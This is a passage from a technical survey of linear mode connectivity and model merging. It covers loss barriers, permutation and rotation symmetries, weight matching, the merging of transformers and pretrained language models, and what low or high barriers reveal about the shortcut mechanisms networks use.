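The copies at k = 0 separate because they see different data orders. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this difference to see how sensitive training itself is to small changes in the weights. They trained a network to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training with the same batches and image augmentations, so any barrier at the end had to come from that change.

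For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a barrier. The same kinds of changes caused much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, at 10% of the scale of the initial random weights, caused one.

The training recipe affected the size of the barriers but did not remove the early sensitivity. Barriers were smaller with larger batches, with a wider and shallower network, and with a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises. The optimizer Adam and a penalty on large weights both made them larger. Even a wide, shallow network with a warm-up ten times as long had barriers after changes made at initialization. Reordering one copy's hidden units to match the other's did not lower the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had learned different functions.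 They acknowledge that a better matching method might find an order that lowers them.

Starting from a pretrained network made training far more stable, though the benefit depended on the pretraining. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and vice versa. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining was about as unstable as ordinary training, while fine-tuning from the final checkpoint was much more stable. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

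For language models, more pretraining sometimes reduced stability. The researchers fine-tuned MultiBERT, a text model with published pretraining checkpoints, on five language tasks, starting from the checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the tasks, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo, a model that generates text, also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers speculate that a model can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle. They note that Juneja and colleagues had found in 2023 that differences in training noise alone can put fine-tuned language models in different basins.

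These experiments also weaken the argument from distance. The survey on model merging gives a bound that becomes tighter as two models get closer, and uses this to explain why a shared checkpoint helps. Barriers did grow with the distance between the copies in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between barrier size and distance in the fine-tuned language models. A bound of this kind can be correct and still predict poorly which pairs will merge well.

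### Merging networks that began from different weights

A decentralized training experiment appears to show that networks do not need a shared start. In decentralized training, several computers, called agents, each train their own copy of a network and exchange weights directly with one another. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 32 agents and, in most runs, gave them different random starting weights.

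Each agent had 4,096 images, mostly from a few classes, so no agent's data was representative. Training lasted 300 rounds of 100 steps. In every round, each agent had a 20% chance of averaging its weights with those of one randomly chosen peer, or about 60 exchanges per agent. At the end, the researchers averaged the weights of all the agents once.

Before that final merge, the agents' networks did poorly on test images from all classes, about as poorly as networks that had never exchanged weights. The merged network was much more accurate, and nearly as accurate as one trained with a central server that regularly averages all the copies. The result held across several data sets, optimizers and patterns of communication, but all the experiments were in image classification.

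The loss landscape here differs from the one in the fine-tuning experiments. Zhu and colleagues mapped the region between 16 of the networks and found a ring of high loss around a central basin of low loss. The agents' networks lay on the ring, and their average fell into the basin. No barrier separates the networks from their average, but the networks are not modes of the full task, because each has a high loss on it. The researchers call a set of models mergeable if some weighted average of them has a loss no higher than the average of their losses under the same weighting. This is a modest test, because it is easy to meet when the models do badly.

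The agents were not independent either. When two agents with unrelated weights both switch to the average of their weights, their squared distance from the group's mean falls by about half. With a 20% chance of an exchange per round, the squared spread of the starting weights shrinks by about 10% a round. Ignoring changes from training, about 4% of it remains after 30 of the 300 rounds, and almost none at the end. The differences between the starting weights therefore disappear early, and later exchanges keep pulling the networks back together as training on each agent's own data pushes them apart.

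Zhu and colleagues argue that the accumulated exchanges do not explain the gain, because if they did, the agents' own networks should already have performed almost as well as the merged one. But an agent trains for an average of about 500 steps between exchanges, on images from only a few classes. That could make its network a poor general classifier even if its weights stay close enough to the other agents' weights for averaging to work.

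In the paper's control experiment, 16 agents trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 without any exchanges, and the average of their weights had close to zero accuracy throughout training. The paper's theory also gives no support for merging networks with different starts, because its main theorem, on how fast the averaged network improves, assumes that all agents begin with the same weights. The paper's bound on how far the agents can drift apart becomes infinite when they never communicate.

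Zhu and colleagues also report that merging failed when 32 agents started from the same pretrained image model, CLIP ViT-B/32, and trained entirely alone. This is an extreme case, because each agent passed over its small, skewed set of images more than 900 times, far more than in ordinary fine-tuning. It still shows that networks that start from the same pretrained model can move too far apart for their average to work.

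## Reordered units and other symmetries: aligning networks before averaging

Part of the distance between the weights of two separately trained networks is unrelated to what they have learned. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute exactly the same function with their units in different orders. Reordering hidden units is a symmetry, meaning a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs the same. Researchers have therefore tried aligning independently trained networks before averaging them, by applying symmetries to one or both so that their weights correspond.

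### Swapping two hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first unit reads x₁, the second reads x₂, and the output is

f(x) = 3·relu(x₁) − relu(x₂).

In this example, the network has two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 3 and −1. Swapping the units gives a second network with incoming weights (0, 1) and (1, 0) and outgoing weights −1 and 3. It computes the same function because it adds the same two terms in the other order. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both units incoming weights (½, ½) and an outgoing weight of 1, so the output is relu(x₁ + x₂). Each original network outputs 3 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1), while the averaged network outputs 1 for both.

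The same swap works in any hidden layer of a deep network if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. If P is a permutation matrix (a matrix that only reorders rows or columns), W_ℓ becomes PW_ℓ and W_ℓ₊₁ becomes W_ℓ₊₁Pᵀ. A layer of n units has n! possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023) estimated about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. The random seed determines which arrangement a training run reaches.

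The earlier two-weight example has a different symmetry, called rescaling. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the output unchanged, so every setting (c, 4/c) outputs 4x. Halfway between (1, 4) and (c, 4/c), however, the output is (1+c)²/c times x, which is 6.25x at c = 4 and about 102x at c = 100. The loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though a curve of zero loss joins them. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because SGD tends to settle on balanced weights, whereas it is equally likely to reach any order of the units.

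Reordering can matter for curved paths too. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) examines linear networks with invertible weight matrices, whose zero-loss solutions can form separate pieces that no zero-loss path connects. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign of a weight matrix's determinant, which gradual changes of coordinates in the hidden layer cannot do. After a suitable reordering of units, a zero-loss path joins any two of these solutions.

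### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the units accounts for essentially all the barriers between networks trained with SGD. In their conjecture, a wide enough network has a set of solutions that SGD reaches with high probability, and the units of each solution can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between any two of them. The reordered solutions would then all lie in one basin.

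There are too many possible orders to check directly, so the researchers compared independently trained networks with copies of a single trained network whose units had been shuffled at random. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups were very similar. In both groups, the barriers in shallow networks rose and then fell as the layers widened, and barriers grew quickly with depth.

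Ainsworth and colleagues object that this similarity does not support the conjecture. Undoing the shuffle always removes the barrier between shuffled copies, but independent networks could have equally high barriers that no reordering removes.

Entezari's group also searched for good unit orders with simulated annealing, a randomized search. It barely lowered the barriers when aligning five networks at once. With two networks, it lowered the barriers in shallow networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers, but found no useful order for VGG-16 or ResNet-18.

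Their theorem covers untrained networks with one hidden layer. With high probability, some reordering of the hidden units brings the interpolated network's output within about h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the same interpolation of the two networks' outputs, where h is the number of hidden units and d the number of inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving this bound takes 256 times as many hidden units with two inputs, and 2¹⁵⁷² times as many with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect alignment at practical widths.

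### Weight matching as an assignment problem

Git Re-Basin provided more direct evidence, because its algorithms find specific orders. The best known of them, weight matching, looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product of the two vectors. Finding the best orders for all the layers together is NP-hard in networks with more than two weight layers, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time:

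1. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist.
4. Reorder B's layer to match, move to another layer, and continue until no layer changes.

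In the two-unit example, A's first unit scores −3 with B's first unit and 1 + 9 = 10 with B's second. A's second unit scores 1 + 1 = 2 with B's first and −3 with B's second. The crossed pairing has the higher total, 12 against −6, and choosing it undoes the swap.

Every change raises the total score and the number of orders is finite, so the algorithm always stops, though not necessarily at the best order. It took 33 seconds on ResNet-50 and needs no training data. Ainsworth's group also tested two other algorithms. One pairs units whose outputs are similar on training data. The other takes more compute and trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest barriers of the three, but only by a small margin.

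All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. Weight matching also removed it between two ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but these were 32 times as wide as the standard design, with roughly a thousand times as many weights, and used layer normalization instead of the usual batch normalization. The barrier shrank as the networks widened, but neither ResNet-20 nor VGG-16 became linearly connected at standard width. For two standard-width ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67% and the merged network classified 51% of the images correctly. With an earlier alignment method that makes a single pass over the layers, the merged network classified 1.4% correctly.

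Weight matching also failed early in training, on some networks trained with unsuitable learning rates, and on a newer design whose layers allow few reorderings. A better order might exist in these cases, so they do not refute the conjecture. But some solutions provably have none. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small classifiers that recognize points with x₁ below zero and x₂ above zero. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify perfectly, but none of the four possible reorderings keeps the loss low along the straight line between them. They chose these weights by hand, so the conjecture can still hold for the solutions that SGD finds.

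### REPAIR and shrunken activations

Even well-matched units are not identical, and averaging two signals that differ shrinks them. If a unit's input has variance σ² in both networks and the two inputs have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

With a correlation of 0.4, the merged unit keeps 70% of the variance, or 84% of the standard deviation. If this shrinkage compounded over 20 layers, less than 3% of the original standard deviation would remain, and the deeper layers would receive much weaker signals than any in training. This is called variance collapse.

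In 2022, Jordan and colleagues proposed REPAIR, which rescales the inputs of the merged network's units after alignment so that they vary as much as they did in the original networks. This requires some training data to measure the signals, but no gradient steps. For networks with batch normalization, a simpler remedy is to recompute the stored averages for the merged weights in a pass over the data. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for the ImageNet result above, at the suggestion of Jordan's group.

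### Whether width can replace reordering

Wide networks have more possible orderings of their units, which could explain why alignment works better on them. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* by widening networks without reordering them. They averaged pairs of independently trained classifiers and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell at the midpoint. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and an MLP is a fully connected network.

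| Network and width | Data | Accuracy lost without reordering | Accuracy lost after weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 16 times | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, 16 times | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16 times | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The plain average lost little accuracy, and less than the aligned average in three of the four cases, though the results varied considerably between pairs.

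The explanation starts from the cross terms that spoiled the earlier averages. Let a_A and a_B be the outputs of a layer in the two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights of the next layer. The averaged network computes

¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A).

The last two terms feed one network's signals through the other's weights. Ito's group found that these terms nearly vanish in very wide networks, because each network's weight matrices act on only a few of the many available directions. Two independent networks then hardly interfere with each other, and their average behaves like an ensemble of the two. Training with a weaker penalty on large weights makes the matrices use more directions, and the effect disappears. This may partly explain why the ResNets in Entezari's experiments, which had no such penalty and were much narrower, kept high barriers at every width.

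The signal still halves at every layer. In an eight-layer network of this kind, the final scores are 1/128 as large as those of the ensemble. The ranking of the classes does not change, but the predicted probabilities become so nearly equal that the cross-entropy rises. Ito and colleagues therefore multiplied the scores by a constant fitted on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. After this correction, the barriers were between 0.01 and 0.09. Without it, the straight line between these networks has low error but not low loss, so they are linearly connected only in a looser sense than usual.

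In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) reordered units to make the cross terms as small as possible, whereas weight matching tries to make the two networks' weights similar. For VGG-11 networks of standard width on CIFAR-10, the parents' mean accuracy was 86.7%. Averaging their weights gave 60.9% without reordering, 80.4% after weight matching, and about 87% with the new method. Even with this method, ResNet-20 had to be 16 times as wide for the average to match its parents.

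This team also merged networks with different training data, which is closer to merging specialists. In one pair of ResNet-20 networks, one had learned classes 0–4 of CIFAR-10 and the other classes 5–9. They shared five outputs, so the first output stood for both class 0 and class 5. The researchers added the aligned weights instead of averaging them, to avoid the halving. The merged network reached 83.3% on all ten classes, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of its parents. Weight matching did worse than a plain average in all three experiments with different training data, so making weights similar can evidently do harm when the networks have learned different things.

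### Aligning three or more networks

Suppose weight matching aligns network B with A, and network C with A. Averaging all three also requires low loss between B and C, but neither step compares B with C. If a unit's weights in B point 40 degrees to one side of its weights in A, and its weights in C point 40 degrees to the other side, then its weights in B and C are 80 degrees apart.

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) named the two situations weak and strong linear connectivity. In the weak form, every pair of networks can be connected by reordering units, but the reordering may differ from pair to pair. The strong form requires a single order for each network that connects it to all the others at once. Only the strong form would put all the networks in one basin, and they found that earlier experiments supported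 only the weak form.

They did find that one reordering can align many related networks. A reordering that aligned two finished networks also aligned their partly trained versions at each matching step, as well as the sparser versions produced by pruning. It also aligned every network in one linearly connected basin with a target network in another. For three independent networks, aligning two with the third lowered the barrier between those two, and this worked better in wider networks. They therefore conjecture that strong connectivity holds at sufficient width.

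Even with only two networks, adding width does not always lower the barrier. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied small ReLU networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As the networks widened, the barrier that remained after reordering fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

To merge several networks, Ainsworth and colleagues repeatedly align each one with the average of the others. When they merged five MNIST networks this way, the result had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the original networks, but its accuracy of 98.3% was slightly lower than any of theirs. Averaging more networks also worsens variance collapse. If signals have a correlation of 0.4, averaging two keeps 70% of their variance, while averaging five keeps 52%.

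### Symmetries inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks above are small image classifiers. Language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block of ordinary hidden units. This design has more symmetries than the order of the hidden units:

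- **Head order.** The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference.
- **Transforms inside a head.** A head compares tokens through the product of its query and key matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M leaves this product unchanged. The matrices that carry the head's content to its output allow a similar change. Some ways of encoding a token's position restrict these transforms.
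- **Rotations of the residual stream.** Every layer that writes to the stream can multiply its output by a rotation G, as long as every layer that reads from the stream first multiplies by Gᵀ. The two cancel. The normalization step in between divides a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change.

Rotation is not available in the feed-forward block, because its nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.

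Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used reorderings and rotations to align small transformers trained from different random weights. Their learned matching starts from the result of weight matching. At each step, it picks a random point between 40% and 60% of the way along the line between the two networks, runs the network at that point on training data, and adjusts the symmetry transforms to lower the loss. These adjustments improve the alignment without changing either original network's function. The table gives the loss barriers on test data for image transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and for two six-layer versions of the language model GPT-2 trained on books.

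| Alignment | Image transformers | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching unit outputs | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, rotating the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching removed most of the barrier even when it could only reorder the residual stream. Allowing rotations removed the rest in the image transformers and about three quarters of what remained in GPT-2. Learned matching hardly changed the orders of units and heads that weight matching had found and adjusted the rotation only slightly.

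Training the transforms may also have a drawback when there are more than two networks. Theus and colleagues cite *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) for the argument that orders trained on the loss may fit the landscape around one pair too closely. If so, when two networks are each aligned with a third, training on the loss would be less likely than weight matching to align them with each other.

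### Aligning pretrained language models

Li and Shen applied learned matching to much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used public pairs of pretrained models with the same design, and added the transforms inside attention heads. They also learned separate transforms for each network, so that both could move toward each other. This adds no freedom, since transforms on one network alone can always produce the same alignment, but it makes training easier. On Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment, 4.75 after weight matching, 0.42 after one-sided learned matching as in Theus's work, and 0.23 after the two-sided version.

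The next table shows how the two-sided method performed on pairs of larger networks. The last two columns give perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two networks | Perplexity at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
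| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The barrier does not grow with size within the Pythia family, but the two Pythia networks in each pair were trained on almost the same data, one on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a copy without duplicates. The barrier was higher for the Hugging Face pair, in which one network was trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. It was higher still for the OLMo-7B pair, whose midpoint has more than four times the perplexity of either network. Li and Shen suggest differences in data, starting weights and training dynamics as possible reasons, but their experiments do not separate these.

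The barriers are low because the transforms were trained to reduce the loss of interpolated networks, which is the quantity the barrier measures. The researchers trained them on WikiText and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. The result is evidence that a low-loss line exists between suitably transformed networks, but it doesn't show that independently trained language models line up without such training. Weight matching, which uses no text, left Pythia-1B's barrier as high as before. Unlike plain averaging, learned alignment also needs data and training, which took about a day on four graphics processors for the seven-billion-weight models. Researchers usually skip alignment for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their units already correspond.

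At the midpoint of the line between two language models, the merged model has higher perplexity than both original networks for every pair in the table, but some points near the ends of the line do better on WikiText than the ends. The largest image transformers that Li and Shen aligned had ImageNet accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%, but accuracy on the line between them fell as low as 69.4%.

Performance drops more on tasks other than predicting Wikipedia text. Li and Shen tested Pythia-1B, without giving it any examples, on three sets of multiple-choice questions: PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), SciQ (science), and ARC-Easy (school science).

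| Model | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 71.0% | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| Interpolated without alignment | 54.4% | 35.5% | 29.1% |
| Interpolated after two-sided matching | 56.4% | 64.4% | 37.2% |

PIQA questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and the aligned model scores only a little higher. A model can therefore have a barrier of 0.23 on WikiText and still lose most of an ability that both parent models had. Li and Shen think that aligning on more text might preserve more of these abilities, but they have not tested this.

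## What a low barrier says about how two networks behave

As the aligned Pythia-1B networks showed, a low barrier on one data set leaves open how networks behave elsewhere. Two networks can match in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- Equal loss on a test set. If two classifiers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, they have the same accuracy, but they may disagree on as many as 200 images.
- Equal predictions. The two networks give the same answer to every example in the test set.
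- Equal mechanism. The two networks reach their answers in the same way. Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass. A network that recognizes cows by shape and one that recognizes them by the grass may give identical answers until someone shows them a cow on a beach.

A low barrier is direct evidence only about loss. For example, a network might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ encodes an object's shape and x₂ its background. If x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer y on all ordinary data, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect, and so is every point on the line between them, because (1−α)y + αy = y. There is no barrier and the two networks make the same predictions on this data, but one uses only shape and the other only background. On an unusual input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, they output 1 and −1, and the network with their averaged weights outputs 0.

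There is more evidence for an inference in the other direction, from a high barrier to a difference in behavior.

### Text classifiers that follow different rules

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a pretrained text model, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. For each task, they compared models that differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, in two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a new final layer. They tested each model on ordinary validation data and on a diagnostic set, whose examples reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts that work on ordinary data.

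| Training data | What the classifier decides | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | HANS: pairs that share words or phrases although the second sentence does not follow |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | PAWS-QQP: questions with their words reordered, which can change the meaning |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | Sentences from linguistics papers that the training data do not draw on |

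A classifier can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share words. This rule fails on a pair like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". HANS contains many such pairs, and a model that strictly follows the rule gets all of them wrong.

The researchers grouped the models without using the diagnostic sets:

1. For every pair of models, they measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the straight line between them, on 512 ordinary examples.
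2. They computed the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier above the chord on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss is 0.4 at both ends, 0.2 a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 0.35 in the middle. The usual barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds 0.4. The convexity gap is 0.15, because the middle is that much higher than the two low points around it.
3. They used the gaps as distances in spectral clustering, an algorithm that sorts items into groups from their pairwise distances.

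The models fell into two groups on each task, with small gaps within each group and large gaps between the two. The table gives the average scores. QQP uses the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the duplicate questions and flags few others. CoLA uses a correlation between predicted and true labels. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
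| MNLI, ordinary | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, shared words | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The contrast is clearest for MNLI, where the two groups are half a percentage point apart on ordinary examples but the larger group is three times as accurate on HANS. The 12 models in the smaller group behave as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Models in the larger group are more sensitive to grammar, but they tend to accept the second sentence whenever it is a complete phrase of the first, even when it does not follow. Such a model might conclude from "If it rained, the match ended" that the match ended. Even the larger group scores well below 50% on HANS, so it still relies on shared words, though less than the smaller group does.

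This is a counterexample to the claim, supported by Neyshabur's experiments on image classifiers, that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model end up in one basin. Among the study's 100 MNLI models, a random pair has about a one-in-five chance of coming from different groups. Averages that land on the barrier between the groups are less accurate even on ordinary examples.

Juneja and colleagues tested several other explanations. Sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when a model's weights change slightly, poorly predicted the model's HANS score. Reordering units did not help, because the matching algorithm from Git Re-Basin left the units within each attention head in their existing order. Longer training did not merge the groups either. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those near the center of either group moved further in.

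Curved paths were easy to find between a model that relied on shared words and one that relied on them less. Ordinary loss stayed nearly constant along these curves, but loss on HANS peaked partway. A continuous path of low loss can therefore pass through networks that behave very differently on unusual inputs.

Juneja and colleagues also report results that limit what the grouping shows:

- On QQP, the ordinary scores separate the groups better than the diagnostic scores do. The gap between the group averages is seven standard deviations of the larger group on ordinary data and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. The groups may therefore differ in something other than the rule that PAWS-QQP tests.
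- The smaller CoLA group is a single model out of 48.
- RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups.
- Training the new final layer alone before tuning the rest of BERT removed most of the grouping.
- The plain distance between two models' weights predicted diagnostic scores about as well as the convexity gap did, so the barrier may not be what matters.

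Nobody appears to have repeated the grouping experiment on a current generative language model. The BERT result is enough to refute a universal claim about basins, but it is weak evidence of how often today's fine-tuned models split this way.

### Networks that use a planted cue

In the BERT experiments, the rules emerged by chance and the researchers had to infer them. For *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues built shortcuts into their data on purpose. In one data set, they added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that depended on the class, so a network could identify the class from the box alone. In another, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing whose class matched.

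They define a mechanism through interventions, which change one property of the input and leave the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if the change does not raise its loss:

L(original data) = average of L(data with property i set to a random value).

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. For example, a network that ignores a box in the image is invariant to moving the box, so it is not mechanistically similar to a network that relies on the box. This definition is stricter than requiring equal predictions on the original data, but it still concerns behavior, so two networks could meet it while carrying out different computations inside.

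Lubana and colleagues prove that, given enough spare capacity, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even when their mechanisms differ. In experiments with ResNet-18 and VGG-13, simple low-loss curves connected networks that used a box cue in the images to networks that did not. Reordering the units did not remove the loss barrier on the straight line between them.

They then conjecture that if no symmetry can remove the barrier between two solutions, the solutions must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments on deeper networks. In these experiments, they pretrained networks on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it still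 relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box.

A barrier also appeared at small learning rates when the box had predicted the class perfectly during pretraining. In that case, the pretrained network had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism to classify images without boxes.

The conjecture does not imply that two networks with a low barrier between them use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues say their claims allow linear connections between dissimilar networks, and they give linear models, like the shape-and-background network above, as an example. They consider such cases mainly theoretical and expect them when the two mechanisms are similarly complex.

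The conjecture is also hard to refute. Standard-width ResNet-20 networks trained on the same images still have a loss barrier between them after weight matching. If such a pair showed the same invariances in every test, a defender could say that a better ordering of units would remove the barrier, or that some untested intervention would reveal a difference between them. The conjecture's practical value depends on a good alignment method and a well-chosen list of interventions.

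### Fine-tuning away from the original basin

If staying in the same basin tends to preserve a shortcut, leaving the basin might help to remove it. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) puts this idea into a training loss:

L_CBFT = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) L_invariance.

L_clean is the ordinary cross-entropy on a small set of images without the cue. For L_barrier, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images with the cue, and penalizes its distance from 1. This pushes the network toward weights separated from the original ones by a barrier of moderate height. L_invariance is the squared distance between the average features of each class with and without the cue, summed over the K classes. It steers the network toward ignoring the cue.

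Lubana and colleagues compared CBFT with other methods, using 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 when 80% of the CIFAR-10 pretraining images had a box. In the last column, the box stays but the picture behind it changes, and the class that the box indicates counts as correct. A network that ignores the box should score about 10% there and about the same in each of the other three columns.

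| Method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
| CBFT | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

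Ordinary fine-tuning scores about as well as CBFT on clean images, but the other columns show that the network still relies on the box whenever one is present.

CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the network still used the cue. At the same share of images with boxes, its accuracy was 34.6% without a box, 69.3% with a matching box and 23.0% with a random one. The experiments only partly support the conjecture, because the invariance term directly trains the network to ignore the cue. In tests that removed one term at a time, both terms mattered. According to Lubana and colleagues, the barrier term moves the network to a different mechanism and the invariance term selects the desired one.

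### Features along a low-loss line

The loss depends only on a network's final output, but each layer also produces an output of its own. Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked at the features, meaning the outputs of all the units in a layer for a given input. They call two networks layerwise linearly feature connected if, at every layer ℓ and every point on the line,

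c · f_ℓ((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) = (1−α) f_ℓ(θ_A) + α f_ℓ(θ_B)

for some positive number c. The features of the interpolated network then point in the same direction as the interpolation of the two networks' features, though they may be longer or shorter.

"Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity: The Layerwise Linear Feature Connectivity" tested image classifiers that were linearly connected, either because they shared early training or because their units had been aligned. It compared the features of a network with interpolated weights to the same interpolation of the two original networks' features. In nearly every layer, the cosine similarity between them was close to 1, and they usually had nearly the same scale. Independently trained networks without alignment did not have this property.

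If features at the output layer are linear along the line between two networks, each network on the line outputs a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. When both networks rank the correct class first, the average does too, so it can be wrong only where at least one of them is wrong. If each network has an error of at most ε, the error on the line is therefore at most 2ε. Two networks with 5% error could still have a point with 10% error between them.

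The proof that features interpolate needs two conditions. Let a_A and a_B again be the two networks' outputs at one layer, and W_A and W_B their weights at the next. Suppose the features of the averaged network are already ½(a_A + a_B) at the first of these layers. The next layer then receives the four-term expression given earlier, which includes the cross terms W_A a_B and W_B a_A. The first condition, commutativity, requires these cross terms to have the same sum as the other two terms:

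W_A a_B + W_B a_A = W_A a_A + W_B a_B.

The four-term expression then becomes ½(W_A a_A + W_B a_B), the average of the two networks' inputs to the ReLU at that layer. The second condition, weak additivity, requires that applying ReLU to this average gives the average of the two networks' ReLU outputs. The argument starts at the input, which is the same for both networks, and repeats layer by layer. The same algebra works at every other point on the line.

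Commutativity is equivalent to (W_A − W_B)(a_A − a_B) = 0. It holds if the two networks have the same weights or the same features, but it only requires that the difference in weights gives zero when applied to the difference in features. In the experiments, weights and features often differed substantially while the product of the two differences was close to zero. The equation also helps explain alignment, since weight matching is meant to reduce the first factor and matching units by their outputs is meant to reduce the second.

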